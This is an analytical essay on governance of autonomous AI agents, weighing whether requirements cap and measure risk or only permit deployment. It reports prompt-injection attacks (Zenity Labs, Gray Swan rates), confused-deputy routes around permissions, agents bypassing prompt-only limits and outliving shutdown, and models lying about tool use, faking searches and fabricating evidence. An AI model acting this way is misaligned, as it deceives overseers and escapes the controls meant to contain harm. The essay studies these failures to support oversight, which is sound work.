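# Do governance requirements limit the risk of autonomous AI agents, or only permit their use?

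## AI agents, the requirements placed on them, and the argument in dispute

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools and with limited human involvement. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, draft reports and make payments. Governments, standards bodies and companies have responded with governance requirements, which are rules an organisation must meet before or while it uses an agent. Typical requirements include a risk assessment, limits on what the agent can access, a named person responsible for it, and records of its actions.

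People who write and study these rules disagree about what they achieve. Defenders argue that governance requirements limit risk that nobody had measured or taken responsibility for, and make someone responsible for it (the bounding claim). Critics argue that the requirements mainly make autonomy lawful and easy to approve, whether or not the risk falls (the permission claim).

### What an agent is

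Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. Engineers add written instructions, a memory and tools that connect the model to other software.

Suppose an online retailer that also lets independent sellers trade on its site puts an AI agent in charge of refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent's model reads the message alongside the retailer's instructions and writes a request, in a fixed format, to look up the order. Ordinary software runs the lookup and returns the record. The model compares the record with the refund policy, perhaps asks the customer for a photograph, and then writes a request to the payment system for a $40 refund. The retailer set the goal but left the agent to choose the steps. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the freedom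 to set the goal "goal autonomy", which people keep, and the freedom to choose the steps "solution autonomy", which they hand over to the agent.

Agents differ a great deal in how much they can do, and IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, separates two dimensions. The action-space is the range of actions open to the agent, which depends on its tools and on its permissions to use them. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent decides for itself how to proceed, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. The refund agent could sit at any of four corners:

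| | Can only read orders and policies | Can also pay refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed procedure, with staff approving each step | Looks up the order and fills in a form for staff | Prepares a payment, which goes out once a member of staff approves it |
| Chooses its own steps | Investigates the complaint and recommends an answer | Investigates, decides and pays |

An agent can also be partly autonomous. In the example, the agent pays refunds of up to $100 on its own and passes larger ones to a person.

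Two real cases resemble the invented one. Fortune reported that Air Canada's chatbot told customers about a refund policy that did not exist. The harm began with a false statement, but an agent with a payment tool could have acted on the same error and sent the money. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts a 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and managed stock competently, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version did better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

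### Risk, and the parties who share it

IMDA treats risk as a function of a harm's likelihood and severity. The simplest such function multiplies them. Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 requests a day, wrongly pays one in 200, and loses $40 each time. The expected loss is then 1,000 × 1/200 × $40, or $200 a day. One fraud a year costing $73,000 would give the same daily average, but a retailer that easily absorbs the small losses might not survive the large one. The average doesn't show this difference, so likelihood and severity need separate attention.

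Severity grows with the sensitivity of the data an agent can reach, the range of its actions and the difficulty of undoing them. Likelihood grows with autonomy, the complexity of the task and exposure to material from outside the organisation. IMDA lists all of these factors, and several apply to the refund agent, because money is hard to recover once a customer has it and the agent routinely reads messages from people outside the organisation. Those messages expose it to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read.

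Attackers can also get in through third-party components. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, includes a scenario about a customer support agent. An organisation adds another company's scheduling component without checking its privileges. An attacker takes over the component, uses permissions that the system granted at start-up and never rechecked, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

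Residual risk is the risk that remains after the organisation has applied its safeguards. If the retailer makes its payment software check every refund against the order record, and wrong payments fall to one in 500, the expected loss falls to $80 a day, which is the residual risk from this kind of error. IMDA warns that some risk will always remain, and the organisation has to judge whether it is tolerable. Once someone with authority declares it tolerable, it is accepted risk. A risk can be accepted without being measured, so the retailer's head of customer service could approve the agent without knowing whether the expected loss was $80 or $800 a day.

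Five parties have a part in this risk:

- The model developer trains the language model.
- The system provider builds a working product around the model, such as customer service software.
- The deployer, here the retailer, puts the agent to use.
- Users work with the agent or give it requests, as the retailer's support staff and its customers do.
- Affected third parties bear the results without having had any part in producing them, like an independent seller whose balance shrinks when the agent refunds one of the seller's customers.

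(The words vary. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, also calls the organisation in the retailer's position the deployer, whereas Reed and colleagues call it the user.)

Knowledge is unevenly spread along this chain. Developers know their model's weaknesses but not how a given retailer will use it, and a retailer that understands its refund business may never have heard of those weaknesses. A risk can also arise from how two components interact, and Reed and colleagues point out that such a risk may not appear until the agent is already in use.

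### What the requirements demand

The requirements come from regulation, private standards and advisory documents. Reed and colleagues compared four regulatory systems (the United Kingdom's rules for online platforms, data protection and financial services, and the EU AI Act) and found much the same cycle in each: identify the risks, add safeguards, watch for failures, and correct them. Private standards set similar requirements. AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents, has a control to "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions", which *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites as an example of an objective that an auditor can check. The Singaporean and Australian documents are advice, and become requirements in the strict sense only where a law, contract or company policy adopts them.

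Seven kinds of requirement recur.

- A risk assessment obliges the deployer to work out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would do.
- Permission limits confine the agent to the data and tools that its task needs, so that the refund agent can pay customers but cannot change prices.
- A named owner, or risk owner, is the person or organisation that must answer for the agent's risk and is expected to manage it.
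- Human approval means that certain actions, usually costly or irreversible ones, wait until a person agrees to them.
- Logging leaves a record of what the agent read, which tools it used and what it did.
- Monitoring means that people or software watch the agent at work and raise an alarm when it behaves unusually.
- Incident response is a plan, which the deployer should have rehearsed, for stopping the agent, containing the damage and recovering from it.

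Human oversight is the wider term for arrangements by which people monitor, approve, stop or reverse an agent's actions, and it combines several of these arrangements. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when the agent needs approval.

### The bounding claim

Defenders of governance rarely set out their case as a formal argument, but its steps can be put in order:

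1. Without governance, nobody measures an agent's risk and nobody has the job of answering for it.
2. Governance requirements cap what the agent can do.
3. They make its risk measurable.
4. They assign the risk to an accountable party.
5. That party then has a motive to keep the risk low.
6. Human oversight gives that party the means to do so.

The conclusion is that the risk becomes bounded and owned. "Bounded" can mean capped harm, a limit on the worst loss that holds however the agent behaves. It can also mean a probability bound, an upper limit on how often a harm occurs, supported by evidence at a stated confidence. "Owned" means that an identifiable person or organisation must answer for the risk.

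The lack of basic information about agents already in use supports premise 1. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 of the most widely deployed agents. It was compiled because basic questions had no clear answers, including who was developing the most influential agents and in which fields organisations were using them. Responsibility can also be lost within a single firm. *Deontic Policies* describes financial companies that bring in an agent to support human decisions, then gradually relax the confirmations and raise its thresholds until it has the powers of a high-risk system but is still governed by the rules of a cautious pilot. In the phrase it quotes, "no one made a bad decision; no one made the decision at all". The refund agent's limit could rise from $20 to $500 in the same way, through increases too small to prompt a discussion.

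The gap between firms has a different cause. Fortune (2026) describes a shopper who asks an agent to find a shirt but not buy it, then discovers a charge. The retailer can show an order from the shopper's account, the agent's provider the instruction not to buy, and the payment service the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task the shopper set.

Premises 2 and 3 describe how requirements affect the risk. An agent with no payment tool cannot pay anyone, and an agent whose payment tool rejects sums above $100 cannot send $5,000 in one transfer. Logs and tests affect what people know about the risk. If the retailer records 10,000 refunds and checks them against its orders, it can calculate how often the agent was wrong, which it could not do without the record.

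On premise 4, *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) defines ownership precisely for software projects as a "Responsibility Anchor", a role that can be traced to a natural person or an established position in an organisation and has formal authority to accept or reject residual risk. An agent may do the work and be recorded as having done it, but it never has the authority to accept the risk. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines ownership more broadly, saying that someone should be answerable for the agent's actions, the business process it carries out and the guardrails around it.

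The same work gives a reason for premise 5. Dismissal and legal liability deter employees but not agents, so any deterrent must apply to a person or a firm. A manager whose budget pays for wrong refunds has a reason to want fewer of them. Premise 6 adds the practical powers such a manager would need, including the ability to approve costly actions in advance, interrupt the agent mid-task and reverse what it has done.

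The premises support different parts of the conclusion. The cap on harm follows from premise 2 without any measurement, and the bound on probability follows from premise 3 without any cap. Premise 4 alone would be enough to establish that somebody owns the risk. Defenders usually go on to argue that the risk is also smaller, and premises 5 and 6 support that further step. The argument can therefore succeed in part, and a retailer could end up with an owner for the risk but no bound on it, or the reverse.

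### The permission claim

The rival argument is shorter:

- (a) A governance requirement states a condition for putting an agent to use, or for keeping it in use.
- (b) A deployer can meet the condition without making harm less likely or less severe.
- (c) So the fact that a deployer has met it shows only that the deployer is allowed to go ahead.

The wording of the rules supports (a). The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call governance, accountability, monitoring and human oversight "essential prerequisites". Gardhouse and colleagues similarly observe that, under the EU AI Act's voluntary code for the most capable models, developers assess risk to determine whether it is acceptable, so that they may deploy the model.

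For (b), critics such as Reed and colleagues argue that most of the duties the Act places on organisations using high-risk AI are duties of care. An organisation that fulfils them guarantees that monitoring exists, but not that it will avoid harm. They also warn that governance may become "a performative exercise" where nobody can see why an agent acts as it does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) similarly warns that the mere presence of human overseers may create an illusion of control, and adds that blame for failures can shift from the designers or the organisation to the individual overseer.

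Nominal governance meets its formal requirements without changing the likelihood or severity of harm. Without breaking a rule, the retailer could file a risk assessment, name its head of customer service as owner, store logs that nobody opens and have a tired employee click "approve" on every refund above $100. The agent would still wrongly pay one request in 200.

Premise (b) is that this can happen, not that it always does. The permission claim can therefore be true even if the requirements limit risk. The claim is only that compliance is not, by itself, evidence that they have done so.

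Some requirements can limit an agent's risk while others only permit its use. A payment system that rejects large refunds limits what the agent can do as soon as the retailer installs it, regardless of who signs the paperwork. A signed risk assessment may be required for launch without changing the agent at all. Other requirements could do either, depending on how the retailer uses them. The refund agent's log can help limit risk if someone at the retailer uses it to find error rates and changes the agent in response. If nobody does, the log is only a record to show an auditor.

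## Limiting what an agent can do: when the worst harm is really capped

Premise 2 of the bounding claim is that governance requirements cap what an agent can do. This is clearly true of some agents, and their deployers can calculate the worst possible daily loss with one multiplication. For other agents no such figure exists, even when the deployer has followed the same guidance. Much of the confusion comes from deployers calling the risk "bounded" in both cases.

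### Three meanings of "bounded"

If the retailer's head of customer service tells the board that the refund agent's risk is bounded, she may mean that the harm is capped. A cap is an amount C that the loss on a given day, L, can't exceed whatever the agent does, even if its model malfunctions or an attacker takes control of it. To establish C, she has to inspect the software around the agent, but she doesn't need to know how often the agent makes mistakes.

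She may instead mean a probability bound, such as 95% confidence that the agent loses more than $1,000 on no more than one day in 100. Supporting that bound requires testing the agent or watching it work, and the bound doesn't limit how much the agent could lose on the days when it loses more than $1,000.

Or she may mean only that she has accepted the risk, which does not limit L. Accepting a risk can still be sensible. An executive who signs knowing that the loss cannot exceed $50,000 has accepted a capped risk, but on paper her signature looks the same as that of an executive who signs with no figure for the maximum loss.

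### Singapore's framework

Premise 2 concerns capped harm, but guidance on capping harm can end in accepting risk, and Singapore's framework is a clear example. Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information announced the first version in Davos in January 2026, according to her ministry's launch notice, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. The first of its four parts is headed "Assess and bound the risks upfront".

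IMDA's full list of risk factors, some of them already mentioned, has five for impact and five for likelihood. Applied to the refund agent, they look like this:

| Factor | Affects | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of error in the field of use | Impact | Low, because the agent handles payments |
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Reads names, addresses and orders; worse if it remembers them between sessions |
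| Access to external systems | Impact | Sends requests to a payment company |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Reads orders and policies, and pays refunds |
| Reversibility | Impact | Poor once a customer has the money |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Chooses its own steps |
| Complexity of the task | Likelihood | Moderate, since it weighs evidence against a policy |
| Exposure to external systems | Likelihood | Reads messages and photographs from strangers |
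| Supply by an outside party | Likelihood | Higher if a vendor runs the agent and the retailer cannot see inside it |
| Complexity of the system | Likelihood | Low for one agent, higher once several interact |

IMDA illustrates each factor by comparing two agents, such as one that executes financial transactions and one that summarises internal meetings. A deployer can learn from these comparisons which agent deserves more caution, but not how much more. The factors have no weights or units, so a deployer cannot add them up to a loss in dollars.

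After the assessment, a deployer can limit the agent's permissions to those it needs, a principle IMDA calls least privilege. For example, a coding assistant that already has current software documentation may not need to search the web. The deployer can also restrict the agent's autonomy by making it follow a set procedure, and restrict its area of impact by running it in a closed environment and preparing a way to take it offline.

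For premise 2, the most useful advice is IMDA's recommendation to use deterministic limits, enforced by software rather than by the agent's instructions, wherever possible. If the retailer writes "never refund more than $100" in the instructions, the model will usually comply, but it processes that sentence along with everything else in front of it, including customer messages that may contain contrary instructions. If the payment software rejects any request above $100, the model's interpretation no longer matters. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for running personal assistants, IMDA warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" a limit that exists only in a prompt. Some risks, such as harmful content, are hard to address with fixed rules, and for these IMDA allows safeguards that themselves use a model. Where a limit is less reliable, it recommends adding more monitoring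 or human review.

A cap also has to specify whose actions count toward it. If the retailer runs ten copies of the refund agent and the payment software counts refunds separately for each copy, together they can refund ten times the daily maximum in the risk assessment. IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically, listing it in a central register, and tying it to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Permissions should generally expire with the task or session, the agent should not be able to pass them on, and users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems have gaps. They were designed mostly for a single person with fixed permissions, and they work poorly when an agent acts for several people or creates further agents.

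Once the limits are in place, the organisation must still decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and IMDA sets no maximum loss or failure rate for that decision. This is reasonable because a tolerance that suits a retailer's refunds would not suit a hospital's prescriptions. But as a result, a deployer with a hard ceiling in place and one with only a few prompts and a completed list of factors may both declare their remaining risk tolerable.

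### The Dayos tickets

One of the framework's case studies shows how much judgement can sit inside a well-organised set of limits. Dayos, a Singapore company that sells automation software, replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent that reads every internal request and either resolves it or passes it to a person. Before launch, the company scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores put every type into one of three tiers, as IMDA reports:

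| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Resolves the ticket with the user's confirmation; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 2 | 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Production deployments, security changes, permission modifications | Nothing |

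Tier 3 has the firmest limit. If the agent's account has no permission to deploy software, the agent cannot cause direct harm by deploying bad software. However, the agent also sorts the incoming tickets. If only its own reading of a ticket keeps it away from security changes, a misread ticket could lead it to act on one. IMDA describes what each tier allows but doesn't specify what enforces it. In tier 2 the safeguard is an engineer's approval, which depends on how carefully the engineer checks the agent's work.

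Tier 1 has no dollar cap. Dayos relies instead on reversibility, reasoning that errors leave no lasting damage because staff can undo every action in this tier. This is true of the settings, but less clearly true of their consequences. If the agent gives the wrong person access to a shared folder, an auditor can withdraw the access days later but cannot take back any files the person has copied.

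The border between tiers is also debatable. Dayos puts access requests in tier 1 and permission modifications in tier 3, yet granting an access request changes somebody's permissions. There may well be a sensible distinction, since joining a mailing list is very different from becoming an administrator, but somebody had to draw it, and the agent has to apply it to each ticket. The percentages also measure share of tickets rather than risk, and one password reset for an impostor could do more damage than a year of status inquiries.

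### A cap on refunds, and none on the database

The refund agent can have a cap in the full sense. Suppose the retailer's payment software accepts no refund above $100 and no more than 500 refunds a day, counted across every copy of the agent. The most the agent can pay out is then

500 refunds × $100 = $50,000 a day.

The $50,000 daily cap holds even if the model is faulty, a customer tricks it, or an attacker fully controls it. The likely loss is much smaller. The agent in the earlier example lost $80 on an average day when its refunds were checked against the order record. But the cap resets each day, so an agent that kept going wrong could lose $350,000 in a week. The retailer still needs someone to notice the problem and a quick way to stop the agent.

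In another case that IMDA collected, Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, uses this kind of limit for its own payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues the agent a credential that fixes which employee records it may use and the most it may transfer in total, which is base salaries plus a margin. Every action passes through a secure area of the computer's hardware, which blocks anything outside those terms. The agent never receives salary figures or account numbers. The credential does cap what the agent can transfer, but the cap is more than a month's base pay for everyone on the payroll, because the agent has to be able to move that much money to do the job.

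Now suppose the retailer lets the refund agent edit the customer database, perhaps to correct addresses. Even if the retailer limits the agent to 500 edits a day, it can't calculate a maximum daily loss, because the loss from a single edit has no fixed limit. If a delivery address is wrong, the retailer may lose one kettle. If an email address is wrong, a stranger may be able to reset the password and take over the customer's account. If the retailer uses the database to contact buyers about a safety recall, a wrong entry could leave a dangerous heater in someone's home. The damage depends on what other people and systems later do with the record, which the agent's permissions don't control.

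Edits can also get around the original limit. Staff decide on refunds above $100 by looking at the order history. If the agent can rewrite that history, employees may approve large payments while following every rule. The agent's own payments still cannot exceed $50,000 a day, but the retailer can now lose more than that because of the agent. This is the best argument for IMDA's advice that deployers withhold write access to sensitive databases unless the task strictly requires it.

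### What a cap depends on

The refund limit works because of four conditions, and they apply to any agent:

- The agent cannot alter whatever enforces the limit.
- The limit covers every route by which the agent could cause the harm.
- Losses from separate actions add up, and one loss does not set off others.
- Someone can reverse the action, or the deployer can price it in advance and count it as lost.

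Reversibility matters most for actions with no dollar amount. Refunds are hard to recover, but the $50,000 calculation already counts every refund as lost. With an edited record, the retailer can limit the damage only by undoing the edit before anyone relies on it.

These conditions are easiest to meet with one agent and a short list of tools. Adding tools can violate them even when each tool is harmless on its own. For example, a customer service agent might reasonably have one tool that looks up orders and another that sends email, but with both it can send a customer's home address to a stranger. A deployer that sets limits tool by tool will miss this risk.

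### When agents work with other agents

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, describes more ways limits can fail when agents interact. In one example, a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000. Partway through a negotiation lasting several days, the company realises that it meant $10,000 and corrects the figure in its access system. The agent, which checked its authority only at the start, closes the deal above the new limit. The limit fails even though it sits outside the agent and the agent does not tamper with it, because nothing checks it at the time of purchase. A check before every important action would have prevented this.

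An agent can also take a forbidden action through another agent. An agent without a permission asks one that has it, and the second agent treats the request as legitimate. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem. If the refund agent has no access to the customer database but can send requests to an account-management agent that does, the retailer still has to count the database among the ways the refund agent could cause harm.

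Some routes appear only after the deployer has made its assessment. Researchers at the security firm Zenity Labs used a prompt injection to make an agent create a new chat connection, through which an OpenClaw bot then took messages from the attackers. A related difficulty is that helper agents may keep running after someone shuts down the agent that created them.

Losses are harder to add up when one agent's output becomes another's input, because one error can cause others. IMDA gives the example of a supply chain in which one agent invents a stock figure and later agents order far too much or too little. A limit on the number of mistakes by the first agent would not help, since it made only one. Nor can a deployer count on the later agents to catch the mistake. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a study of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a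 flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure. Later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

An odder case comes from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When it asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and the agents then treated the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching for it while people repeatedly told them that it did not exist. The only harm was wasted time, more than eight hours for each agent, and a limit on running time would have ended the search sooner. But limits on what each agent could read or write would have made no difference, because creating an empty file is one of the most harmless things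 an agent can do.

An agent's action is harder to reverse once it involves another organisation. If an agent wrongly cancels an order in the retailer's own system, staff can reinstate it. If an agent commits the retailer to a purchase, the supplier may ship the goods or engage subcontractors before anyone notices, and the retailer must then rely on the supplier's goodwill, the contract or a court to undo the deal. Both sides can agree in advance on a cooling-off period, which gives people time to catch a bad deal but sacrifices some of the speed that made the agents attractive.

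Because of these interactions, agents that are each safe alone may not be safe together. A deployer cannot find the cap on a whole system's harm by adding up the caps for its agents. It also has to examine the connections between them, including connections to agents that belong to someone else. A retailer that runs a single agent may already be part of a larger system if its customers use their own agents to request refunds.

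### When many firms use the same model

Even if the cap holds at every firm, the firms together can still face a large loss. Suppose 1,000 retailers run refund agents with the same $50,000 daily limit, and each agent fails completely on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, on average one retailer a day loses $50,000. But if all the retailers use the same model, and one malicious message makes every agent fail at once, they lose $50 million together on one day in 1,000 and nothing on the other days. The average loss is the same in both cases, and no retailer exceeds its limit. But an insurer that covers them all could face a loss that appears in none of their risk assessments.

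*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The agents in AI Village came from several companies, and they all searched for the same list, which did not exist. Buying models from different suppliers therefore offers some protection, but less than it seems to.

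Similar behaviour across firms can also harm people whom no deployer's cap protects. In German petrol retailing, profit margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms, although the algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. Because the sellers gained from the higher margins and drivers paid for them, a limit on the sellers' losses would not have protected the drivers. Those algorithms were not built on language models, but language-model agents have converged on high prices in simulations.

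### Narrow agents, and what they cost

Defenders of caps can fairly reply that nobody has to build agents this way. A deployer can give an agent few tools, a set procedure and fixed formats for its messages to other systems, and put hard limits on how often it acts and how much it spends. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this locking down the operating scope, and treats it as a workable choice even for agents that deal with unknown parties. Testers can check the result by taking the model's place and trying to get around the limits. The $50,000 refund limit passes this test easily, because the payment software applies it no matter who or what sent the request.

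Many firms already work like this. The Gradient Institute consulted businesses in 2026 and found that they rarely connected agents to one another by design, and that their public-facing agents mostly processed documents or answered queries under strict guardrails. In IMDA's case studies, Bank of Singapore uses agents to draft memos on where clients' wealth came from, but leaves the decisions to staff. The drug company MSD, by default, stops agents that come with a supplier's software from acting outside that software. For deployments like these, premise 2 is often true, or the deployer could make it true with modest effort.

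These limits make the agent less useful. Under a $100 limit, every customer with a broken television has to go to a member of staff. If a faulty batch of kettles brings in a rush of honest claims, the 501st customer has to wait until the next day. The retailer can double either limit to shorten the queue, but that also doubles the worst-case loss.

Limiting what an agent can do sacrifices more value when the agent is more ambitious, because much of that value lies in handling tasks nobody listed in advance. Conventional risk assessment needs such a list. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, many agent projects never get past the experimental stage because assessors will not approve behaviour they cannot characterise. Projects usually win approval by narrowing the agent until its possible actions fit the assessment, which also rules out many of the tasks that made it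 worth building.

For an agent meant to do the varied work of an office employee, the Gradient Institute suggests two other approaches. The agent could submit each plan for approval before carrying it out. Or the deployer could treat it more like an apprentice, gathering evidence of its fitness over time instead of relying on a single assessment before launch. But a good record is at most evidence about how often the agent fails, and it doesn't limit the harm a failure can do.

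## Measuring the probability of harm: what testing and track records can show

Premise 3 of the bounding claim, that governance requirements make an agent's risk measurable, depends on how much a deployer can learn about the chance of failure from a clean record. This can be calculated fairly exactly. The retailer can learn within weeks how often its refund agent pays the wrong customer. It would need years to learn how often the agent does something disastrous, and by then it would probably be running a different agent.

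### Risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight gave the classic account of which uncertainties people can measure. He called the measurable kind "risk" and kept the word "uncertainty" for the rest. People can measure a risk by calculating the odds from an object's structure, as with a six-sided die, or by counting past cases, as with warehouse fires. (The examples come from FEE, an American foundation that teaches economics.) Neither method works when a situation is too unusual to belong to any group of similar cases, and Knight thought many business decisions were like this. People still put odds on such decisions, but without a count of earlier cases to support them.

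Nobody can yet calculate an agent's failure rate from the structure of its model, so a deployer has to estimate it by counting failures in past cases. This is easy for wrong refunds, because the agent handles 1,000 similar requests a day and the retailer can check them against its orders. But if the agent can also edit the customer database, the retailer may want to know how likely the agent is to corrupt the contact list for a safety recall, and the retailer has no past cases to count. Wrong refunds are therefore a measurable risk, while a corrupted contact list falls under what Knight called uncertainty. A risk assessment may still rate the likelihood of both as "low".

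### What a clean record proves

Suppose that an agent fails with probability p each time it acts, and that one failure makes the next neither more nor less likely. The chance that it completes n actions without failing is (1 − p)^n. A tester who has watched n clean actions wants to know how high p could still be. By the usual convention, she rules out any value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest value left is the one that solves

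(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate the highest plausible failure rate when a test finds no failures. After 1,000 actions without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the agent fails no more than three times in 1,000.

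Suppose the retailer wants to show that its agent's serious failures, such as sending a customer's bank details to a stranger, happen less than once per million actions. The agent would need to complete about three million actions without such a failure, which takes a little over eight years at 1,000 requests a day. If it fails once in that time, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the test takes 13 years.

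The trials also have to be representative of the work the agent will do. If a fault appears only when two discounts overlap during the December sale, a clean record from June is no evidence that the fault is absent. The calculation also assumes that p stays the same, but p may change when the supplier replaces the model, and the old record then describes an agent that the retailer no longer uses. With a new model every six months, the retailer never collects more than about 180,000 actions from one version, enough for a limit of one in 60,000. It could keep the earlier count by arguing that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, but the limit would then depend on that argument being correct.

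Engineers studied this problem decades ago for aircraft and nuclear plants. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993), showed that a tester who knows only that a program has run for some period without failing can give it only even odds of running for the same period again. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli (1993), considered software that must fail no more than about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this limit takes three billion hours without failure, or more than 340,000 years on one machine. The paper also argued that running several separately written versions side by side does not solve the problem, because the versions may fail together and nobody can test how often that happens to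 the precision required.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND, applies the same reasoning to driverless cars. The American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If deaths occur, as they would in any large fleet, estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

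### Driverless cars, the best case for measurement

Ten years later, one company has covered much of that smaller distance. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, reported more than 220 million miles without a human driver up to the end of March 2026, in a statement that CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes. The company compared its crashes in five areas with those of human drivers in the same places over the same period, regardless of who was at fault. Waymo also publishes how many crashes it believes its cars avoided, and from that one can work back to roughly how many they had:

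| Crashes involving | Reduction | Crashes avoided | Expected of human drivers | Waymo's own | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 94% | 47 | 50 | 3 | 82% to 99% |
| An airbag deploying | 82% | 305 | about 370 | about 67 | 77% to 86% |
| Any reported injury | 82% | 707 | about 860 | about 155 | 79% to 85% |

The intervals in the last column are calculated from the crash counts alone and treat the human rate as known exactly, so a full calculation would make them somewhat wider. Still, luck does not explain three serious crashes where human drivers would have had fifty, and even the low end of the first row, 82%, would be a very large reduction.

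The fall in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but the largest record of its kind, at 220 million miles, is still too short to establish this directly. Even if nobody had died in those miles, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, higher than the human rate RAND used.

This comparison relied on several things that office agents mostly lack. Driving has a natural unit, the mile, and whether an airbag deployed needs no interpretation. Human drivers have also left decades of records on the same roads. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), an earlier study covering 56.7 million miles, built its human baseline from police crash reports and state mileage figures. Like the retailer, though, Waymo updates its software, so the 220 million miles cover a succession of versions. They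 support confidence in the current version only to the extent that Waymo's updates rarely make the cars worse.

### Why agents in offices are harder

Agents' work has no standard unit of measurement comparable to the mile for driving. A refund, a database edit and a week of bargaining with a supplier could each count as one action or as hundreds. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that nobody can list all the sequences of actions an agent might take or all the ways it might fail, and that thorough testing of tasks with many steps costs more than most deployers can afford. The EU AI Act judges performance by accuracy, consistency and robustness, but Gardhouse and colleagues find all three a poor fit for agents. For example, an agent can get every lookup and message in a refund case right and still pay a fraudster with a convincing story.

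An agent's record in one workplace also may not hold in another. Anthropic's vending-machine agent had improved in the company's own offices, but it later lost money when it served journalists, who had good reason to test what they could get out of it.

A failure rate is less useful when attackers cause the failures deliberately. The security company Gray Swan tested how often prompt injection could take control of various models. Across 15 attacks, the success rate ran from 2.3% for the best model to 94.3% for the worst, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. Even for the best model, the chance of a successful attack can be much higher than 2.3%, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 2.3% chance of working, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Unlike an accidental hazard,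 a successful attacker would also repeat the method and tell others about it.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tested a way to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. After release, the researchers repeated the count on real traffic to check their forecasts.

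Their largest test drew on about 700,000 replies from the model GPT-5.4. By the rule of three, a sample that size would exclude any failure more common than one in 233,000. The researchers claimed only to exclude failures more common than about one in 35,000, because they assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it turned up at least ten times, and they allowed for as many as ten new kinds. At the refund agent's pace, that limit would still permit a failure every five weeks. The method offers little for rarer failures. In the paper's example, a simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of catching a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million.

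The results also show that an update can change a model's behaviour substantially. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate at which the model lied about its use of tools more than tripled, from 65 to 206.8 per 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast this closely, at 198.2. It did much worse on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had run a search, forecasting 1.7 per 100,000 when the actual rate was 35.2. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that the new model would behave like the old one, although they were usually better where behaviour had changed a lot.

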